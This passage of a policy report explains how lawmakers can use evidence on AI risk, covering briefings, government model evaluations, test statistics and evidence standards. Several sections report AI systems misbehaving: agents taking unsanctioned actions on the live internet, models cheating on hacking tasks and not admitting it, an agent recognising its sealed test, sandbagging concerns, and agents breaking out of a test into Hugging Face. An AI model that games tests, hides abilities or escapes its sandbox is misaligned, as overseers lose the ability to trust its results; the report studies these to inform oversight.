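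This kind of failure is hard to classify as a lack of either skill or will. The cities wanted the answer enough to run a trial, and they got it in a form they could use. Better technical advice would not have helped much, because they had no one whose job was to act on the result.

Regular contact with researchers may do more than a single session. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial with 96 US congressional offices. Staff from the programme being tested asked some of the offices what they were working on in child and family policy, then matched them with researchers who could answer quickly. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024), these offices were over 20% more likely than the others to introduce child and family bills that included research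 evidence. They did not introduce more bills. The people who ran the trial had also developed the programme, and a bill that cites research may still be bad, but the result suggests that offices will use evidence that helps with work they already have.

### How far this carries over to AI safety

None of these experiments asked officials to choose between AI safety measures, such as mandatory outside testing and mandatory incident reporting. Most presented one policy at a time, so they show whether officials can be persuaded to like a measure, not whether they can pick the better of two. Choosing may be harder, because officials have to compare costs and weigh different kinds of evidence.

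AI safety research also rarely produces a number like the ones in these studies. Researchers can measure how many more people pay their taxes after a reminder letter, but nobody can yet count the disasters that a testing requirement prevents. Officials therefore have to reason from indirect evidence, which none of the experiments required. AI companies will also lobby against a costly duty, while nobody lobbied against reminder letters. The ten-point rise in Brazil is probably closer to an upper limit for AI rules than to a forecast.

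### Briefings on AI risk

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of briefings on AI risk. The closest thing is a record kept by ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave to British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group asked them to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and mentioning the risk of extinction.

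When García Martínez first showed the statement to parliamentary staff and a few MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that about 48.5% of parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. It compares the campaign with eight others and judges it among the fastest. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

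Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have signed after a single email, or after a year of alarming news about AI. The people who agreed to a meeting may also have already been more worried. The signatures are good evidence that politicians from different parties will take a public position on a risk that many of them had barely heard of, but they are poor evidence of technical judgement, because a parliamentarian can sincerely support binding regulation without knowing which regulation would work. The campaign has probably done more to make Parliament willing to act than to improve its ability to make technical decisions.

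Who gives the briefing affects what lawmakers learn. Technology executives had a prominent place at the Senate's 2023 AI forums, where they were asked what rules they could accept. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes a very different group of speakers for September 2026: Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk; and Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Leaving the companies out removes their conflict of interest, but a senator who heard only these speakers would hear little from specialists who think the risk is small.

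Lawmakers mean different things by AI risk. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography of real people, and a third about AI systems refusing to help the military, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). A briefer who starts with extinction may not address the risks that concern the lawmakers in the room.

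### Giving a useful briefing

Legislators pay most attention to research when they have a decision to make. Zelizer found that briefing one legislator also changed the positions of colleagues who shared the same office, by nearly 80% as much as briefing them directly. This spillover occurred with bills that reached the floor but not with bills that died in committee, presumably because legislators only ask a colleague's opinion when they need one. Researchers should therefore find out when a committee will draft or amend a bill and have their explanation ready by then. Legislatures can help by leaving more time between publishing a bill and voting on it, one of the remedies proposed in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*.

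A briefing should also suggest something the listener can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI later helped an MP draft an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. An amendment to an existing bill or an extra line in an existing reporting duty will usually be easier to adopt than a new programme, for the same reason that cities kept changes to letters they already sent.

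A busy legislator who is given a ready-made option may not consider any others, which lobbyists can exploit. Zelizer's one-page reports are a good model because they were fairly neutral. They described the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost, and the caucus did not endorse the bills. A one-page report on a choice between AI safety measures should also describe the best alternative and what would make it preferable.

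Officials understand uncertainty better when they can see where it comes from. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals. Suppose a tester reports that 15% of attacks got past a model's safeguards. If that was 3 attacks out of 20, the true rate could easily be 5% or 35%, but if it was 300 out of 2,000, the true rate is probably within two points of 15%. An official who hears "We tried 20 attacks and 3 worked" can tell that the estimate is rough without knowing any statistics. The briefer should also say what the testers did not try, since a large sample doesn't help if it leaves out important attacks.

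The main audience for a research briefing is often staff. Senior policymakers rarely have time to read research and rely on more junior people to summarise it, which is why Vivalt and Coville chose to study mid-level officials. Congressional staff help to write bills, and Stanford University invited them to a three-day course in August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In smaller institutions, members do more of the work themselves. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, and 126 of García Martínez's 140 briefings went to the parliamentarians themselves. To find the right audience, a briefer can ask who will write the clause or the voting advice.

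One meeting is seldom enough. The legislators Zelizer studied appeared to respond to repeated messages, and the congressional programme kept returning to offices with new answers. Researchers have another reason to go back when the subject is AI, because a finding about one model may be wrong for its successor a few months later. The veterans' bill shows what can happen when nobody follows up. Anyone who warns legislators about a flaw in a safeguard or a draft law should also tell them when somebody fixes it.

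## Testing models and reading the results

Officials often most urgently need explanations of test results for a single model, and governments now produce some of these results themselves. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some covered models that the public could not yet use, and CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings. Outsiders cannot judge this work from the number of evaluations alone, but AISI publishes enough detail for a reader to follow an evaluation from start to finish.

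### A hacking test from start to finish

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced, for hacking skill.

Testers first need access to the model. Like CAISI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model without the developer's safeguards, which carries a risk. In July 2026, AISI turned off the developers' filters and gave AI agents internet access, as a human attacker would have. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical paper that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Their targets were real people and organisations. None of the attacks succeeded, as far as AISI knows, and the institute has since changed the security of its tests.

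The testers also have to choose a risk area. AISI tests models' hacking ability and their knowledge of chemistry and biology, and each area needs its own specialists and tasks. A minister can't judge the risk of biological weapons from a hacking result. Hacking is unusually easy to score, because a model either breaks into the target or doesn't.

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests only one or two skills, and real attackers have to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with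 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. They can write better instructions, provide better tools, or let the model work for longer. AISI measures the length of an attempt in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed 100 million per attempt at The Last Ones, and no model has finished with fewer than 30 million. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so its 3 out of 10 is a minimum.

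AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much test results can depend on the token budget. Testers often describe a model's ability by the longest task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. An official who saw only the lower estimate would greatly underestimate the models' ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

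An automatic score can make a model look more or less able than it is. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 records of what agents did during tests. They found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model look less able. Cheating can make it look more able. AISI checked several models for actions outside the rules of a hacking task, and all of them attempted some. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so someone has to check the records.

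Readers also need something to compare a score with. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Comparisons with humans are rougher, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and uses estimates for the rest. For a decision about release, the most useful comparison is often with models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a closed model may therefore keep its abilities from attackers for only about half a year, though that could be long enough to fix many weaknesses.

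Finally, the testers have to tell decision-makers what they found. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, which is sound advice whether or not the model can beat strong defences.

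The findings went out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good. A result of 3 out of 10 fits any true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 fits anything from about 26% to 88%. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, so it probably had improved. A memo to a minister should name the exact version tested and be updated when the developer changes the model.

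### From a score to an ability

Officials often take a score on a set of questions as proof of a much broader ability. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with PhDs get only 65% right. A model with a high score can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The score is weaker evidence that it can answer open questions or ones about engineering, and it gives little support to the claim that the model reasons like a graduate student.

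The same mistake could badly distort a decision about biological weapons. Biologists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) biology questions, and models now score far higher. This doesn't mean that anyone with a chatbot can do a biologist's work, because much of that work happens in a laboratory, where experiments go wrong for reasons that exams don't cover. AISI therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory instructions and help somebody work out why an experiment failed.

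A score can also understate a model's ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest standalone hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the small token budget. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could solve. When a model gets the top score, the official should ask for a harder test.

### From an ability to a harm

A model that can hack a simulated network will not necessarily cause a wave of successful attacks, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe.

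The sceptics are only partly right. The number of known attacks can stay low for a while even if the danger is real, because attackers may take months to build a new tool into their methods, some victims don't report attacks, and defenders use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. An official who expects disaster from every high score will raise false alarms, but a quiet month isn't enough reason to relax, since it may be the result of hurried repairs by others.

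Tests in more realistic settings give better evidence of what models can do in practice. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Both bodies have been trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. AISI is building simulated networks with active defenders. In biology, researchers can give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare how well they do in a laboratory. Such trials are slow, so officials will often have to decide before the results are in.

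### From no failures to safety

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing any one test is 1 − p. The chance of passing all 300, if the tests are independent, is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result would be lucky but quite possible. Statisticians conventionally treat a rate as too high to be plausible if it would give a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate here is about 1%. There is a handy shortcut, the rule of three:

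highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still plausibly fail on as many as 1% of similar requests, or 10,000 times in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 tests cannot establish that. A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests would pass all 300 tests about three times out of four, then fail about 1,000 times in a million requests. To bring the highest plausible rate down to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

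Even this is too optimistic if the tests are not independent. If the 300 requests are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the highest plausible rate rises to 10%. The test requests may also differ from real ones. Testers tend to write short, clear requests in English, while real users write in many languages, hold conversations that last for hours and connect the model to their own files and tools.

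A failure rate is even less useful against deliberate attackers, because instead of sending requests at random, they keep trying until something works and then repeat it or share it. To test safeguards, governments therefore need skilled people who look for any way through and report how much time and expertise it took. If a good team finds nothing in a week, a break-in would probably take that team more than a week, but a better or more patient team might still manage it.

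Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI put an AI agent inside a sealed test environment and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could behave well only during tests, or it could sandbag (deliberately do badly) to hide an ability that might delay its release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it judged the risk low but was concerned that test recognition could weaken such assessments.

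Running more tests does not solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3 million perfect results are no more reassuring than 300. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, so finding nothing suspicious there is only weak reassurance. Developers and governments also need to monitor how models behave after release, when they are doing real work.

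### What companies know and governments do not

A government tester may have a model for a few weeks, while its developer has trained it for months and used it internally, and may already have a stronger one. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good example of how much outsiders can miss. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, since a sharp acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined internal data on computing, algorithms and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it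 had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on material readers could not see. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

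Anthropic had plausible reasons for the cuts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But neither reason would stop Anthropic from showing the full report to a government body that can keep secrets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena it.

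Officials who relied on what Anthropic had published would have underestimated the acceleration of its AI development. Anthropic put the figure at 1.7 times in its account of its Haiku 5.5 model, and the estimate rose to 1.9 once METR included unreleased Anthropic models. METR also examined public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated what was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

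Reports on AI risk can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR exercise in early 2026 on the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Companies may be more willing to discuss how an agent could misbehave than how they improve their models.

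Outside evaluators still depend on the companies' consent. The Associated Press story about CAISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without its approval and publicly challenge its redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish. There are good reasons for caution with such material, but a government that wants an independent view of those weapons should not rely on that review alone. Anthropic also chooses who gets these roles. A company cannot replace a government tester with a friendlier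 one, although in the UK and the US it can refuse to hand over a model.

Testers also need to keep some questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, that withholds some questions. Google DeepMind staff stressed that their company could not see the evaluator's questions, and expected this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

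### Making a result usable

An official needs to know how confident the testers are in a result and under what conditions it holds. AISI's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good template. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to AISI's own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble the ones AISI used. The summary "the model can do 16 minutes of hacking" leaves out the success rate and these conditions, which an official needs to judge the result.

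The government should also decide in advance what result would make it act. Suppose it had agreed before April 2026 to warn hospitals and power companies as soon as any model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. AISI's result of 3 out of 10 would have triggered the warning without any argument over the model's exact success rate. A vague threshold is much less useful. Anthropic's safety framework has one for "dramatic acceleration" of the company's research, and Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

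A second team can find mistakes that the first has stopped noticing. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the way its questions were framed. Two government bodies can also check each other's work. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

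Published results that leave out anything useful to attackers also help governments that have no testers of their own. AISI published the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026, a month after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

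## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Officials usually receive incomplete test results, and for some dangers nobody has a good test yet. They then face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early may entrench a useless or harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. If abilities jump suddenly, waiting could even "make mitigation impossible", according to an earlier edition of Bengio and colleagues' report quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

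Some risks are much better documented than others. Fake intimate images and AI-assisted scams already have victims. For dangers that depend on future abilities, officials have laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. That evidence can change quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. By the end of July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. People regained control, so this did not refute the judgement, but an official relying on it in August would have wanted an updated one.

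### The case for a high bar

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required large AI developers to write and follow safety plans. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That year 17 researchers put the principle more carefully, writing that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

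There are good reasons to require evidence before regulating AI. A licence or ban based on a mistaken theory of harm is hard to remove, and it uses up staff and political support that a better measure will need. Evidence also helps officials choose where to intervene. For example, if tests show that a chatbot gives someone trying to make a biological weapon little more help than a search engine does, checking who buys biological materials may protect people better than restricting the chatbot, because it can also stop attackers who never use AI. Forecasts of catastrophe also differ so widely that, without some standard of evidence, policy may follow whichever forecaster has the most influence with the minister.

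People who hold this view want governments to do more than wait for evidence. They want them to speed it up by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety work, and tracking harms afterwards. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

### The case against it

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but they object to a high bar for it. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, so a government that acts only on proven risks will systematically neglect some dangers.

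Evidence about AI harms is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers and regulators could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that simple tests miss.

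Rare disasters add to the difficulty, because a system can work well for years before it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes helped engineers to discount safety warnings. But the example also supports the other side, because the engineers had evidence of danger and gave it too little weight after a run of good luck. Officials can avoid that mistake without lowering their standards if they don't treat a record without accidents as proof of safety.

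The people who produce the evidence may also have an interest in what it shows. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken its money. Because a single old grant would count, the figure is better evidence of how common these ties are than of how much they matter. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high bar had company ties that their article did not list, and one of the five was a vice-president at Meta. These ties are a good reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

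Some evidence suggests that industry does not dominate every channel. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, campaigners, universities and others had sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited considerably more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. But counting citations cannot reveal what a company knows and leaves out, or what it tells officials in private.

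### What tobacco and fossil fuels show

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The next year a cancer doctor told Congress that it should do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify "drastic action". Casper and colleagues compare these statements with the 2024 letter to Newsom, which closely resembles them. The researchers describe a pattern in which an industry facing regulation funds doubtful science, stresses disagreement among scientists and calls for more research.

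The comparison shows that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action, but not that everyone who demands evidence is doing so. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To find out how often such demands are mistaken, someone would also have to count the times governments rightly ignored a false alarm, which nobody seems to have done for this debate.

The tobacco case is also a poor match for the most extreme AI risks. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and Congress was still hearing requests for more proof. Nobody can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. Hiscott notes another difference, that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own products. She suggests the cynical explanation that they want regulators to see them as the only people able to manage those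 dangers.

The lesson from climate change that best applies to AI is about hidden information. Fossil fuel companies predicted severe harm in internal reports while publicly casting doubt on climate science. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does. If a government requires strong evidence before it acts but lets companies keep that evidence to themselves, the companies can block action by withholding it.

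### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules give governments the missing information. Supporters of a high bar for evidence want much of the same information, so both sides could back a first round of laws that requires companies to test, record and report.

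Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for such laws. Governments should:

- set up an institute that studies risks, tests systems and collects good practice;
- make developers register their frontier models, describe what each is for, and report the computing power they use;
- make them assess risks themselves, pay for an independent assessment, and document their plans for reducing risk, their security, their shutdown procedures and what happens after release;
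- give officials the full documents and the public a redacted version, and let courts compare a company's documents with those of its rivals;
- require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and make developers report serious incidents.

They then checked how seven governments were doing in February 2025. Counting up their results gives this table:

| Government | In force | Partly in force | Only proposed | Absent |
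|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Britain, Canada and the United States each had an institute but no other measures in force. No government let courts compare companies' documents. This has changed a little since then, notably through California's Senate Bill 53, which also makes large developers report serious incidents.

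The number of laws is only a rough guide to how much a government knows. Britain met one of 15 objectives, yet its institute has produced some of the most detailed public tests of frontier models. The EU met nine, but its officials learn nothing from a risk assessment unless someone competent reads it. A government with few technical staff should probably start with incident reports and independent assessments, which are more likely to include information the company didn't want to disclose.

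These duties have to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to record risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence of danger in its files, however dangerous its product is. If the law makes every developer document its risks, and courts can see which ones did it badly, avoiding written records is no longer the safest choice.

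Companies may object that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence is for. Their claim that unnecessary paperwork does negligible harm is less convincing, because the paperwork can take up the time of a developer's best safety staff. Several of the duties cover work that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do, so a law could begin with those and add little to their workload.

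### Working out the break-even point

Better evidence will not remove all the uncertainty, and at some point officials have to decide anyway. Sunstein (2014), who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification*. When officials cannot estimate a rule's benefits, they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, and then whether benefits that large are plausible.

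His main example is a 2014 rule that made carmakers fit rear-view cameras. The US transport department expected the rule to cost at least $200 million more than the benefits it could price. It adopted the rule anyway because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. Break-even analysis shows officials that they are in effect valuing these unpriced benefits at $200 million or more, though not what the benefits are actually worth.

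The same method works for an uncertain probability. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 billion a year and the harm it guards against would cost 200 billion. Then:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (cost of the harm × share of the risk removed)

If the measure halves the risk, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (200 × 0.5), or 1% a year. The measure is worthwhile if the harm is more likely than that. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (200 × 0.1), or 5% a year.

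Suppose one adviser puts the yearly probability of the harm at 2% and another at 4%. Both should support the measure if it halves the risk and oppose it if it cuts the risk by a tenth. A good trial of the measure would therefore settle the decision, while further argument about the probability would not affect it.

Doubt about whether a measure works can therefore matter more than doubt about the risk. Both numbers enter the formula in the same way, so the one with the wider range of plausible values has more influence on the result. But a measure can easily have no effect, and then no probability of catastrophe justifies its cost. Effectiveness is also easier to study, because a red team can attack a safeguard repeatedly, while nobody can rerun a catastrophe to see how often it happens.

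Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar result with an economic model. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years, values a life at $10 million, as US agencies roughly do, and ignores future generations. He also assumes that money could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year. The best amount would be zero if either the spending were one-fifth as effective or the risk were 0.1%. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, the average answer was about 8%, but a third of the runs gave zero.

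Jones's results strongly support taking the risk seriously, because even a selfish society could justify spending large sums to reduce it. But governments can't use them to set a budget, because nobody knows how much safety the money would buy, and Jones had to assume the answer.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, points out that officials use break-even analysis when they cannot estimate a risk, but may be no better at judging whether the risk is above or below a threshold. He is most concerned about unlikely outcomes that are far worse than the typical one. Agencies failed to foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown or that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings. In the illustration, suppose the harm costs 200 billion nine times out of ten and 5,000 billion the tenth time. The average cost is then 680 billion, and the break-even probability for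 a measure that halves the risk falls from 1% to about 0.3%. An official who considered only the typical case could reject a worthwhile measure.

Specialists have not agreed on how to weigh a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence, according to Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022). Officials can still repeat the cost-benefit calculation with different assumptions to see which ones change the answer. Research money should go to testing those assumptions.

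### When waiting pays

Waiting is useful only if better evidence will arrive in the meantime and could change the decision. It also has a downside, because the danger continues.

Suppose the yearly risk is 3%, and officials think the same measure is equally likely to remove half of it or a tenth of it. They could find out which with a one-year study. If the measure removes half the risk, it is worth 2 billion a year after costs. If it removes a tenth, it loses 0.4 billion a year. Adopting it and never checking is worth 0.8 billion a year on average. Waiting for the study gains nothing in the first year and 1 billion a year on average after that, because officials adopt the measure only if it removes half the risk. The best option is to adopt it at once, study it while it is in force and drop it if it removes only a tenth, which gains an average of 0.8 billion in the first year and 1 billion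 a year afterwards.

If officials could not drop the measure, waiting would overtake immediate adoption after five years. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay, for AI companies as well as governments. Jones mentions a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does better to adopt a powerful technology later if its harms cannot be undone. Publishing an AI model's weights cannot be undone either. A government could reasonably ask for strong evidence before passing a law it could not easily repeal, and ask a developer for the same before a release nobody could reverse.

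*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends much the same approach, which it calls adaptive governance. Institutions act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise. This depends on officials being willing to withdraw a measure. Giving a rule an expiry date is safer than promising to review it, because someone then has to argue for keeping the rule.

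### Commitments with a trigger

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. An if-then commitment specifies a test result and the action that will follow it. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with making a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model from theft and monitor how people use it.

Transformer presented this idea during the fight over SB 1047 as a way to satisfy both sides. Sceptics get a rule that restricts nothing until evidence appears, and people who expect disaster get a rule that is ready in time. Transformer set out three ways to run such a rule. Companies can make the commitments voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and keep their own, or governments can write the commitments themselves. It preferred the second, because companies under competitive pressure would break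 voluntary promises and nobody yet knew enough to write specific triggers into law. It also warned that passing a law could take 24 months if lawmakers started only after a model had crossed the line.

Many developers' safety frameworks already work this way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a limit. A commitment that applies whenever tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, rather than only when they prove it, shifts the burden of uncertainty from the public to the developer, who is better able to run more tests.

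A trigger has to be measurable. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks rarely quantify acceptable risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. Some of the companies' limits use benchmark scores, which are at least clear, though models may deliberately underperform on the tests. Others are vague, such as Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

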